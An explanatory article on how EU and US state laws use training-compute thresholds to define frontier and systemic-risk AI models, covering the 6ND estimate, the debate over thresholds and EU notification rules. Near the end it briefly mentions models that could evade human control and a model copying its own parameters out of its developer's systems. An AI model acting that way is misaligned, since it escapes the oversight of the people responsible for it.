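# How laws define frontier AI models by training compute and cost, and which smaller and open models fall outside

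## What does it mean to define an AI model by its training compute?

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Lawmakers in the European Union and several American states use it to identify the most advanced models, whose developers then have extra duties, such as assessing the model's risks and reporting serious incidents. The EU's AI Act sets the cutoff, called a compute threshold, at 10^25 operations. Under *Article 51*, a model above that threshold is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" and is classed as a model "with systemic risk". California and New York set their thresholds ten times higher, at 10^26, as Sexton (2026) notes in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, a memo for the think tank Third Way.

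President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set the first compute threshold to take effect. It required companies to tell the US government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, after the EU had adopted its own threshold. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, recounts the order's history.

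### Parameters, data and the stages of training

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, in a fixed arrangement called the architecture. Given some text, a computer predicts what comes next by doing multiplications and additions with these numbers. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) describes training as a repeated process in which data pass through the model and the parameters change in response. What the model can do after training depends on the final values of its parameters.

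The training data are the text, images or other material that drive those changes. Developers measure text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on its Llama 3 models, a token of English averages a little under four characters. A token counts each time the model trains on it. The developer of one model that the Commission studied ran through 61 billion tokens of data 164 times, for a total of about 10 trillion training tokens.

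Most training compute has traditionally gone into pre-training, in which the developer trains the model on a simple task, usually predicting the next token, using a huge and varied collection of text. The resulting model has broad knowledge but does not yet follow instructions.

Fine-tuning is further training, after pre-training, on a smaller and more selective set of examples, which might teach the model to answer questions helpfully or to write better code. In 2024, Heim and Koessler estimated that it usually takes around 1 per cent as much compute as pre-training. The highest figure they knew of, apart from one small robotics model, was about 14 per cent. The original developer can fine-tune a model, and so can anyone else who has a copy of its parameters.

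The developer decides who holds a copy of a model. Some companies keep the parameters on their own servers and sell access. Others publish the parameters, creating an open-weight model that anyone can download, run and alter. An open-weight model can still come with conditions, as Llama 3 did when Meta released it under its own licence.

### Counting operations, and not confusing them with speed

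Lawmakers measure training compute in floating-point operations, or FLOPs. Computers usually handle decimals as floating-point numbers. For example, 12.345 becomes the whole number 12345 with the exponent −3. *Article 3* of the EU's AI Act defines a FLOP as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". For practical purposes, each addition or multiplication counts as one FLOP.

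A great deal of confusion comes from a second quantity with nearly the same name. FLOP/s, operations per second, is the speed of a chip. Pistillo and colleagues compare the two with a car: the speedometer gives the speed, but only the odometer gives the distance, and a threshold in FLOP is a distance. Heim and Koessler work an example with an Nvidia A100, a common AI chip of the early 2020s, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second. Left running at that rate for a week, it executes 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. A slower chip could reach the same total in a longer time, and for the purposes of the law the two runs would be equal. (Many technical papers, Meta's among them, write "FLOPs" for the total, which makes it easy to mistake for the speed. Heim and Koessler recommend "FLOP".)

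Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,384 of Nvidia's later H100 chips, each of which performed roughly 400 trillion operations per second in practice. The full cluster could therefore perform about 6.6 × 10^18 operations per second. It would need to run continuously for about 67 days to reach the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP that Meta reports.

### The estimate C = 6ND

Nobody needs to watch the chips to estimate training compute. For an ordinary language model, two numbers are enough:

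C ≈ 6 × N × D

In the formula C ≈ 6ND, C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) explains where the 6 comes from. For each token, the computer first makes a forward pass, running the text through the model to get a prediction. Each parameter is used in about one multiplication and one addition, so the forward pass takes about 2N operations. The computer then makes a backward pass to work out how to change each parameter to improve the prediction. This takes about twice as many operations, or 4N, because at each layer the computer must calculate how the error depends on both the parameters and the numbers arriving from the previous layer. Together, the two passes take about 6N operations per token, or 6ND for D tokens.

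The largest Llama 3 model, in the version that Meta numbered 3.1, has 405 billion parameters, and its pre-training ran over 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

This agrees with Meta's own figure, which puts Llama 3.1 405B at nearly four times the EU's threshold and a little over a third of California's. EU law therefore presumes that it is a systemic-risk model, but it does not qualify as a frontier model under California law.

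The formula leaves out some work, mainly relating each token to the others in the context (the text that the model processes at once). Kaplan and colleagues find that this work is small as long as the model's width (the count of numbers that represent a token inside it) is well above one twelfth of the context length. Llama 3.1 405B has a width of 16,384, and its context was about 8,000 tokens in the main stage of pre-training, so the omitted work adds about 4 per cent under Kaplan and colleagues' fuller formula. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use the same approximation. They also let providers calculate compute from the hardware instead, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds of use, the peak speed and the share of that speed actually achieved. The Guidelines restate the condition about context length with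 the total number of parameters in place of the width, and practically every language model meets that version.

Training compute depends on the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens, so a model's size alone is a poor guide to whether it crosses a compute threshold. In one of the Commission's worked examples, a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens uses 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. In another, a model with only 600 million parameters uses more compute, 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, because it is trained on 36 trillion tokens.

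### Models that use only some of their parameters

Llama 3.1 405B is a dense model, which means it uses every parameter to process every token. Many other developers build mixture-of-experts models, in which the parameters form separate groups, called "experts", and each token passes through only a few of them. The idle groups add no operations for that token, so N in the formula must count only the active parameters, meaning those used for any one token. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data that estimates the compute of a range of open models, follows this convention and calls 6ND the standard approximation.

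The advertised size of a mixture-of-experts model is a poor guide to its training compute, and using it instead of the active parameter count can change the model's legal status. Suppose a developer trains a model with one trillion parameters, 50 billion of them active, on 20 trillion tokens. The correct estimate is 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU threshold. Using all one trillion parameters in the formula would give 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above both the EU and American thresholds.

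### What more compute buys

A count of training operations makes sense in a legal definition because it is related to what a model can do. Researchers call this empirical relationship a scaling law. They usually measure performance by the loss, which is how badly the model predicts text that it did not see in training, so a lower loss is better. Kaplan and colleagues trained many language models of different sizes and found that, with methods held fixed, the loss fell predictably along a smooth curve as training compute grew by a factor of more than ten million.

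The curve is a shallow power law. In their fit, loss is proportional to C^−0.05, so ten times the compute lowers it by about 11 per cent. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep learning theory, likewise stresses that large multiples of compute can bring only modest reductions in loss. It treats the law as a local empirical model because the slope varies between experimental regimes. But a small improvement in average prediction can accompany a large improvement in useful ability, which is why companies keep paying for more compute.

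Meta relied on this regularity when it planned Llama 3. Its researchers trained small models with between 6 × 10^18 and 10^22 FLOP, then used those results and results from the older Llama 2 family to forecast the 405-billion-parameter model's score on ARC Challenge, a reasoning test. The largest of the small runs used less than a three-thousandth of the final model's compute, yet the forecast was only slightly too low. This one result doesn't prove that every ability is as predictable. Pistillo and colleagues write that loss changes smoothly with compute, but that practical abilities sometimes improve in unexpected jumps.

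The scaling law relates compute to performance only if the developer spends the compute sensibly and training methods stay the same. By Meta's own fit, the best use of its budget was about 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, close to what it chose. A model ten times larger trained on a tenth of the data would have the same 6ND but, by the same fit, perform worse, because there would be too little data to train so many parameters well. In practice, training methods improve, so a given amount of compute produces a more capable model each year, and a threshold fixed in FLOP corresponds to a rising level of ability.

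### The thresholds on one scale

A third, lower threshold is 10^23 FLOP, which the Commission uses as a rough test of whether a model counts as a general-purpose AI model, the EU's term for a model that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. A model meets the test if its training compute exceeds this threshold and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The test is indicative, so a model that can only transcribe speech falls outside the category even if it was trained with 10^24 FLOP.

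The table compares the three thresholds with the training compute of some known models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) gives the figures for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and Google's PaLM. *UberWeb* estimates the figure for Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The last column uses the rate above to convert each total into the number of weeks a single A100 would need at full speed. Real training runs reach perhaps half of that speed.

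| Training compute (FLOP) | Model or legal line | A100 chip-weeks at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | **EU: indicative line for a general-purpose AI model** | 530 |
| 3.1 × 10^23 | GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) | 1,700 |
| 1.7 × 10^24 | Qwen3-8B (8 billion parameters) | 9,000 |
| 2.5 × 10^24 | PaLM (540 billion parameters) | 13,000 |
| 10^25 | **EU: presumption of systemic risk** | 53,000 |
| 3.8 × 10^25 | Llama 3.1 405B | 200,000 |
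| 10^26 | **California and New York: frontier model** | 530,000 |

Each increase of one in the exponent multiplies the compute by ten, so the American threshold of 10^26 is ten times the EU's 10^25 and a thousand times the lowest threshold. Many models fall between the American and EU thresholds. Sexton, citing the research group Epoch AI, reports that at least 30 models were above 10^25 by June 2025 and that only a handful were thought to be above 10^26.

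### How a model can fall outside a law

The most common reason a model falls outside these laws is that it was trained with too little compute. Llama 3.1 70B, the middle-sized model in Meta's Llama 3.1 family, took about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train (6 × 70 billion parameters × 15 trillion tokens). That is under the EU's systemic-risk threshold, although Meta built it with much the same methods as the largest model in the family. The European Commission can still designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, based on other criteria. According to Sexton, the California and New York laws have no explicit provision of that kind.

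A developer's duties can also depend on its revenue. California's SB 53 reserves some duties for "large frontier developers", those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A company with less revenue that trained a model using more than 10^26 FLOP would be a frontier developer but would not have those duties.

Exemptions also depend on what the developer does with the model. The AI Act excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. It also exempts providers of free and open-source models from certain documentation duties if the licence and the information they publish meet set conditions. Providers of open models classed as posing systemic risk do not get this exemption and owe the same documentation as providers of closed ones.

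## Why do lawmakers use training compute instead of measuring danger directly?

Lawmakers want to find the models that could help someone make a biological weapon, attack critical infrastructure or evade human control. Nobody can yet measure that danger reliably, or measure it at all before a model exists. Lawmakers use training compute as a substitute because it is loosely related to danger and a developer can calculate it before training starts.

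Two papers make the fullest case for using training compute, one by Heim and Koessler and the other by Pistillo and colleagues. Heim helped write both, and their lists of compute's useful properties largely overlap. The case for some of those properties is stronger than for others.

### Testing the case for compute

Lawmakers who use training compute assume that models trained with more of it tend to be more dangerous. Heim and Koessler break this assumption into three steps: more compute lowers the loss, a lower loss usually brings greater capability, and greater capability brings greater risk. Risk grows with capability because people can misuse a more capable model for worse purposes, and because more people come to rely on it, so its failures do more damage.

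Scaling laws establish only the first step. For the second step, researchers have found tasks on which larger models did worse, although even larger models recovered on some of them. For the third step, risk also depends on how many people want to do harm and how well society can defend itself. These uncertainties compound. If each step had a hypothetical correlation of 0.8, and nothing else linked compute to risk, the correlation between compute and risk would be only about 0.5. Heim and Koessler themselves call compute "a very crude proxy for risk".

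Compute is at least easy to measure. It is a single number, and it stays meaningful for longer than scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), which go out of date as models improve. No standard method of counting compute existed when Heim and Koessler wrote in 2024, but they thought the details mattered little while the compute of the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year. Their reasoning holds for a model far above a threshold, but a disagreement about which operations to count can decide whether the law applies to a model close to it.

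The strongest argument for using training compute is that developers can estimate it before training begins. A company that plans to use tens of thousands of chips for months has to do so anyway, if only to set a budget, but it can test what the model does only after training it. Developers need some precautions before then. For example, thieves could steal the parameters during training, so the developer needs good security from the start.

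Training compute is harder for outsiders to verify than the two papers suggest. In principle, a cloud company that rents out chips can confirm how much computation a customer used without seeing the model's design or data. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, points out that someone must be in a position to monitor those chips. Outsiders can repeat a test on a released model, but they often can't complete the 6ND formula because they don't know how many tokens the model was trained on. In practice, regulators depend heavily on developers' own reports. Bommasani and colleagues warn that this can fail, citing an earlier AI policy in New York under which companies decided whether they were covered and "null compliance" was widespread.

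A compute threshold is also hard to evade, as long as training methods stay the same. A developer might be able to lower a model's score on one benchmark without making the model much less useful, but cutting its training compute would make the model worse. Training methods change, however, and *Beyond Training* (2026) cites four techniques for building a highly capable model below a threshold, including fine-tuning a smaller model and using more compute when the model runs.

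Finally, training costs rise with compute, so a high threshold spares universities and small companies. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that renting the chips for a run of 10^25 operations would cost about $7 million, and for 10^26 about $70 million. They left out staff and preliminary experiments, and they described their rental price of $1.80 an hour for an H100 chip as optimistic. Their figures also imply that each chip performs more than 700 trillion operations per second. Meta achieved 400 trillion per chip with Llama 3, and at that speed a run of 10^26 would cost about $125 million at the same rent.

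This protection weakens as computation gets cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite evidence that the amount of computation a dollar buys on AI chips doubles every 2.1 years. At that rate, a training run of 10^26 operations would cost the same as a run of 10^25 did seven years earlier. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected that 81 models would exceed 10^26 by the end of 2028.

### A first filter

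Heim and Koessler, like Pistillo and colleagues, support using a compute threshold only to select models for closer examination. They argue that the results of that examination should determine which safeguards a model needs.

Heim and Koessler argue that a cruder measure should trigger lighter duties. A rough measure is enough to require a developer to tell the government about a model, which is a small burden, but forbidding the model's release could be a heavy one and calls for better evidence. Regulators in other fields already work this way. The US Environmental Protection Agency begins an ecological risk assessment by checking whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level, and does a more thorough study only if it does. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to assess systemic risks once they have 45 million monthly users in the EU.

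The AI Act partly follows this approach. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the 10^25 threshold or learning that its model will meet it. The provider can argue at the same time that the model poses no systemic risk, and if the Commission agrees, the extra duties end. Until then, those duties include reducing risks and protecting the model against theft, which is more than a simple filter would require. Heim and Koessler accept this on the understanding that codes of practice will match the safeguards to test results.

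When a compute threshold is used as a first filter, later examination can correct the mistake of catching a harmless model. But a dangerous model below the threshold is never examined unless a regulator can designate it anyway. The AI Act explicitly allows such designations and the California and New York laws do not, so the argument for a first filter supports the EU's threshold better than the two states' thresholds.

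Filtering models by training compute would not suit most AI regulation. Heim and Koessler note that whether hiring software discriminates depends on how an employer uses it, and that a model can infringe copyright regardless of its training compute.

### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

Lawmakers could try to limit danger itself. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) explains what that would involve and why it is not yet practical.

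A risk threshold sets the greatest likelihood and severity of harm that a regulator or company will accept. In US aviation, for instance, a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour. Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds the ideal basis for deciding whether to release an AI model, but they judge current estimates of AI risk too unreliable to determine that decision. A general-purpose model could cause harm in so many ways that it is extremely hard to map them all. A company that must stay under a risk limit also has a reason to produce low estimates.

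A capability threshold describes something a model can do, such as giving usable instructions for acquiring a biological weapon. Once a model reaches it, the developer must add safeguards or stop. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published policies with capability thresholds by 2024. Testing a capability is easier than estimating a risk, but it doesn't account for who will have access to the model or how well prepared society is.

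A compute threshold is easier to apply than a capability or risk threshold, but it is further removed from harm. Koessler and colleagues would have regulators use compute only to choose which models to examine for danger. Capability thresholds would then determine when a model needs more safeguards, and risk estimates would help set those capability thresholds.

### Where 10^26 and 10^25 came from

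AI companies proposed compute thresholds before any government adopted one. In May 2023, OpenAI's leaders suggested a threshold based on capability, or on resources such as compute, as a starting point for governing superintelligence. Microsoft wrote that month that a compute threshold might be "the best option on offer today". Pistillo and colleagues list both proposals, along with several from academics that year.

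President Biden's order followed in October 2023. It set a threshold of 10^26 operations as a placeholder until the Department of Commerce wrote its own technical definition. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, gives at least part of the reason for the number. The most capable models of the time had used 5 × 10^25 operations or fewer, so a model above 10^26 would need at least twice the compute of any predecessor and might have abilities that nobody had seen before. No known model had passed the threshold when Biden signed the order, and Heim and Koessler still found none officially reported above it in July 2024.

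The order set a much lower threshold, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. This suggests that its drafters found the same amount of compute more worrying in some fields than in others. Heim and Koessler are unsure that the lower figure makes sense, because scaling laws are much less well established for biological models than for language models.

California legislators used 10^26 again in SB 1047, a safety bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024. In a letter quoted in ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?*, the bill's sponsor, state senator Scott Wiener, defended the number by arguing that developers had already tested the existing public models for highly hazardous capabilities and that a threshold of 10^26 would exclude those models. His argument supports setting the threshold somewhere above the models of 2024, but it does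 not show that danger begins at 10^26.

In the EU, by contrast, the European Commission says the 10^25 threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models, meaning those that match or exceed the best so far. Tech Policy Press' *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act* recounts that the European Parliament proposed separate tiered rules for foundation models (large models that can serve many purposes) in June 2023, and that negotiators agreed in December on stricter rules for those with systemic risk. Techzine's *EU lets AI developers determine whether to comply with strictest AI Act*, reporting on the Commission's press conference after the deal, called it completely unclear which companies were covered. By July 2024, one model, Inflection-2, was officially above the threshold, and outside estimates put GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra there too.

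The two numbers differ by a factor of ten because the EU wanted to cover the leading models of the day, while the US wanted to cover the next generation. Neither number has changed as the technology has advanced. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update its figure and that it had not committed to doing so.

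### Hooker's objection and the defenders' reply

Some critics consider the compute thresholds arbitrary. The venture capitalist Ben Horowitz, quoted by ABC News, asked what would happen if curing cancer took a model trained with 10^26 operations. The computer scientist Sara Hooker, who led the nonprofit research division of the AI company Cohere, made a more detailed case in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She found that none of the policies with compute thresholds had justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over a larger or smaller number.

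Hooker argues that no one could justify the compute thresholds, because the relation between compute and risk is uncertain and changing quickly. In two years of scores on a public leaderboard for open models, she found that the best models with fewer than 13 billion parameters beat a growing number of larger ones. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, for example, easily outperformed Falcon 180B, which has more than twenty times as many parameters. Hooker credits better data, better training methods and techniques that use extra computation after training. She adds that researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities will appear at which scale, and that some harms, such as toxic text and leaks of memorised private data, already grow with scale in models trained with far fewer than 10^25 operations.

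Her leaderboard evidence is weaker than it looks because it compares parameters, which are a poor guide to training compute. Better data and methods are a more serious problem for compute thresholds because they raise capability without increasing training compute.

In their reply to Hooker, Heim and Koessler agree that compute is a crude proxy, but they say her paper overlooks the threshold's role as a filter and misdescribes the laws that use one. They also expect the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually, which would give regulators time to adjust. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* adds that small models sometimes beat larger ones, but the leading language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute.

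Both sides can be right about the facts, because Hooker mostly compares newer small models with older large ones, while Transformer's point is about the best models at any given moment. A regulator looking for this year's most capable models can reasonably start with the largest training runs. But a threshold written into a statute may have to last for years, and in that time smaller models become as capable as the large ones it was meant to cover.

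Later developments have strengthened Hooker's case. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses pre-training compute as an example of a proxy going wrong, because two other uses of compute have become relatively more important. One is reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for its successes. A law that counts every stage of training can include this, but Heim and Koessler's advice to count only pre-training now looks dated. The other is inference compute, the computation used to run a finished model. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that enough of it could make a model below a threshold as powerful as one above it. *Beyond Training* reviews existing threshold regimes and finds none that attaches a duty to inference.

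*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) makes the best remaining defence, a practical one: compute and cost may be the only workable proxies until governments have agencies that can evaluate AI systems well. The paper argues that there is little harm in using them to decide who must register a model, but that rules restricting a model's release need much more care. Bommasani and colleagues also conclude that compute should not be used alone and works best as an inexpensive initial screen. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) finds that some researchers favour well-designed compute thresholds, some oppose them altogether, and others would accept them in combination with closer measures of risk.

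### What else a legal definition could use

*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* compares compute with the other elements a definition might contain. Each has a drawback for anyone who must apply the law.

| Element | Example | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Technical inputs, such as compute, parameters or data | The AI Act's 10^25 FLOP | They stand in for capability, which itself stands in for risk, and can miss capable models as methods improve |
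| Capabilities | The AI Act's "high-impact capabilities" | Objective measurement is difficult, and usually impossible before training ends |
| Risk | Tasks that pose "a serious risk to security", in Biden's order | Risk is even harder to measure than capability |
| Knowledge of the model | US chemicals law, which treats any substance missing from an official list as new | A regulator would need a proxy for the unknown, or the power to classify models itself |
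| Deployment context | The number of users, one of the AI Act's criteria for designation | It rarely reveals enough about risk to stand alone |

If laws defined models by what people know about them, the category would usefully update itself. Models would leave it as regulators came to understand them, and unfamiliar ones would enter. But a definition based on compute lets a company work out in advance whether a law applies to it.

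An early draft of SB 1047 tried to combine the certainty of a compute threshold with a test of capability. It covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and any model that "could reasonably be expected" to perform as well as one trained with that much compute in 2024. The capability test would have covered efficient models that used less compute, but developers would have had to compare their planned models with a class of model that nobody was known to have built. Legislators later dropped the test and added a minimum training cost of $100 million.

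Computing power has failed as a legal measure before. In the 1990s, US export controls defined a supercomputer by how many million theoretical operations it could perform per second. Ordinary commercial machines soon reached that speed, and the Clinton administration had to revise the threshold repeatedly. Eventually the unit became obsolete, and for several years the controls were, in the paper's words, "ineffective at best".

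Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, American federal courts no longer have to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. If Congress authorised an agency only to update a compute threshold, the agency might therefore have no power to replace compute with a better measure.

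## Which models does the European Union treat as posing systemic risk?

The AI Act classifies a model as posing systemic risk because of its capabilities or impact, and treats training compute only as evidence of these. A model can therefore leave the class even if it was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, or enter it with less. It must first be a general-purpose AI model, which is a lower and vaguer standard.

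### What counts as a general-purpose model

The Commission decided that it could not list the "wide range of distinct tasks" that a general-purpose model must be able to perform, and it wanted a test that small companies could apply easily. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore use an indicator of 10^23 FLOP for models that generate language (including speech and computer code), or images or video from text. The Commission puts language first because a model that can use it can communicate, store knowledge and reason.

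The threshold of 10^23 FLOP for general-purpose models is based on the Act's preamble, under which models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should count as general-purpose. To convert this parameter count into training compute, the Commission estimated the compute used to train eight widely used models with 600 million to 3.8 billion parameters. Seven of the estimates were at least 10^23 FLOP, and the highest was 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

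These are small models trained on a lot of text. By the 6ND formula, a model with one billion parameters reaches 10^23 FLOP only after training on about 17 trillion tokens, which is more than Meta used to pre-train Llama 3.1 405B. Two of the Commission's eight models were trained on 36 trillion tokens. A billion-parameter model trained on 2 trillion tokens would be far below that threshold.

A model trained with between 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP would have been above the threshold for general-purpose AI models in the Commission's draft of April 2025, which set it at 10^22. The Commission explains in a footnote why it raised the threshold. Several of the models it had first used as examples took less than 10^23 FLOP, but academic groups and non-profits had trained them purely for research. The Commission removed them from the sample because it concluded that they did not represent the models the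 Act should cover. This is a reason to exempt university researchers, but it is little evidence of what models in that range can do, and the higher threshold exempts commercial models there too.

The 10^23 figure is only an indicator. The speech transcriber trained with 10^24 FLOP exceeds it and produces text, so it passes both parts of the test, but the Commission considers it too narrow to count as a general-purpose model. The Commission reaches the same conclusion about models that only read text aloud, sharpen images or compose songs. A chess program or a weather model trained with 10^24 FLOP fails the test because it generates neither language nor pictures from text.

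A model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP also counts as general-purpose if it can handle a wide range of tasks. The Commission expects such cases to be rare, but they will probably become more common as developers learn to train equally capable models with less compute.

The Guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission will still base its enforcement on the Guidelines. It can also revise the 10^23 figure without amending the Act, because the figure is not in the Act.

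### Above 10^25: a presumption about capability

Article 51 presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The provider can rebut this presumption with enough evidence.

The Commission expects the level of ability that counts as "most advanced" to rise as models improve. The 10^25 threshold does not rise with it, so over time more models will exceed the threshold without being close to the best. Llama 3.1 405B was among the leading open models in 2024, but a provider releasing a similar model at the end of 2026 would have a good argument that it was no longer among the most advanced.

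Conversely, a small model that matches the best ones has high-impact capabilities under the wording of Article 51, whatever its training compute. In practice, though, its provider may have no duty to notify anyone. The Commission can add benchmarks and other indicators of capability through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation. Without such acts, only compute triggers notification under the Guidelines, through either the 10^25 threshold or a related one for companies that modify an existing model.

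The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 through a package called the Digital Omnibus but kept the 10^25 threshold in Article 51. The European Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026 marks the Omnibus amendments and shows none to that article. A delegated act changing the number would also have appeared there. The Omnibus mainly changed the rules on "high-risk" AI systems, a separate category that depends on how someone uses AI, for instance to screen job applicants. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems will now apply from December 2027, and those for systems built into regulated products from August 2028.

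### When the provider must notify the Commission

Under *Article 52*, the two weeks for notifying the Commission can start as soon as it is known that a model will meet the threshold. This is usually before training, because the Commission expects developers to estimate a model's total training compute before pre-training, and the two weeks begin if the estimate exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

Llama 3.1 405B needed about 67 days of training on Meta's full cluster. Had the rule applied to Meta at the time, the notice would have been due no later than two weeks into the run.

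If the estimate is below the threshold, the provider must keep monitoring compute, and the Commission wants it to do so throughout the model's life, including after release. Suppose a developer plans a run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP and later decides to add reinforcement learning that takes another 2 × 10^24. The threshold applies to cumulative training compute, so the new total of 1.1 × 10^25 exceeds it, and the developer has two weeks after learning this to notify the Commission.

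The notice must give the estimated compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and explain how the provider reached it, including any approximations. If a provider fails to notify, the Commission can still designate the model and fine the provider. The systemic-risk duties then apply from the day the model met the condition.

### How a provider can contest the classification

A provider that contests the classification in its notice must argue that the model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The provider can argue this in two ways, which the Commission treats very differently.

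A provider can argue that its model lacks high-impact capabilities, but it carries the burden of proof. It should supply benchmark results or, if the model is unfinished, forecasts of them from smaller training runs. The Commission also strongly advises the provider to describe anything else relevant to the model's capabilities, such as its architecture, its training data and the tools it will use. The Commission then assesses whether this evidence "manifestly" calls the presumption into question. It takes into account how far the model exceeds 10^25 FLOP, so a provider whose model used 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP has an easier task than one whose model used 10^26.

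Alternatively, a provider can concede that its model is highly capable but argue that it still poses no systemic risk. The Commission will not accept safety measures, such as training the model to refuse questions about biological weapons or filtering its answers, as grounds for leaving the class. In its view the model still poses the risk, and the provider must go on assessing and reducing it. This position makes practical sense, because if safeguards could take a model out of the class, the provider would lose the legal duty to test them and keep them working, even though someone might later find a way around them. The provider can still count the same safeguards towards its duty to reduce risk.

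The systemic-risk duties continue while the Commission considers the provider's arguments, and Article 52 sets no deadline for its decision. If the Commission intends to reject the arguments, it must send the provider a draft decision, give the provider access to the file and let it respond. If the Commission accepts them, the duties end on the day it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, and the Commission can still designate the model later.

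### How the Commission can bring in a model below 10^25

The Act lets the Commission designate a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk, even if it took little compute to train, when its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The Commission can do this on its own initiative or after a formal alert from a scientific panel that advises it.

*Annex XIII* of the Act lists the criteria. They include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and the compute used for training, which the Commission can also gauge from cost, time or energy. Others concern what the model can take in and produce, how it performs in evaluations, how autonomous it is and which tools it can use. The Annex also lists the number of registered end users and the model's impact on the EU market, which is presumed to be high once the model is available to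 at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

A mid-sized model far less capable than the best could qualify if enough businesses depended on it, because a model can qualify on impact instead of capability. The evaluations matter most for small, efficient models, since their parameter counts and compute will not stand out. The Commission may adopt delegated acts to update the criteria.

The provider of a designated model takes on the systemic-risk duties when the Commission informs it of the decision. It can ask for a reassessment after six months, but it must give "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. It can ask again six months after each refusal.

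As of early December 2026, there is no public record of the Commission designating any model as posing systemic risk. The Act also requires the Commission to publish and update a list of these models, subject to trade secret protections, but no such list appears to be public. Outsiders must still work out which models are in the class from estimates of training compute.

The Commission can use this power only on models it knows about. Providers must notify it of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, but below that threshold it depends on the scientific panel, complaints and its own staff to notice that an efficient model has caught up with the leading models. If the model's parameters are already available to download, designation also comes too late to control who has a copy.

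### What each class adds

The duties apply to any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based and whether or not it charges for the model. Offering a model through an app or an online service counts as placing it on the market.

| Class | How a model enters it | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Not general-purpose | It cannot perform a wide range of tasks; text models in this class usually took less than 10^23 FLOP | Nothing under the Act's rules for general-purpose models |
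| General-purpose | It can perform a wide range of tasks; usually more than 10^23 FLOP | Keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content |
| General-purpose with systemic risk | More than 10^25 FLOP, unless the Commission accepts the provider's arguments; or designation | All of the above, and also notify the Commission, test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft |

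The duties in the middle row are about information and copyright. The technical documentation, for example, covers the model's architecture, how the provider trained and tested it, and how much energy this used. Providers of open-source models are exempt from some of this paperwork if they meet certain conditions. Only the duties in the bottom row require a provider to test whether its model could help someone make a weapon. A general-purpose model trained with between 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP, such as Llama 3.1 70B, can therefore enter the EU market without such a test, unless the Commission designates it as posing systemic risk.

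The European Commission describes four continuing duties under Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. They must assess and reduce EU-wide risks. They must report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The Commission counts a serious security breach as an incident, including one where a model copies its own parameters out of the developer's systems. Providers must also protect both the model and the hardware it runs on.

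These duties last for the model's whole life, which in the Commission's view starts with the large pre-training run. If a provider later fine-tunes its own model, it is still the same model, so the provider cannot leave the systemic-risk class by releasing the update as a new model. If another company modifies the model, that company usually becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

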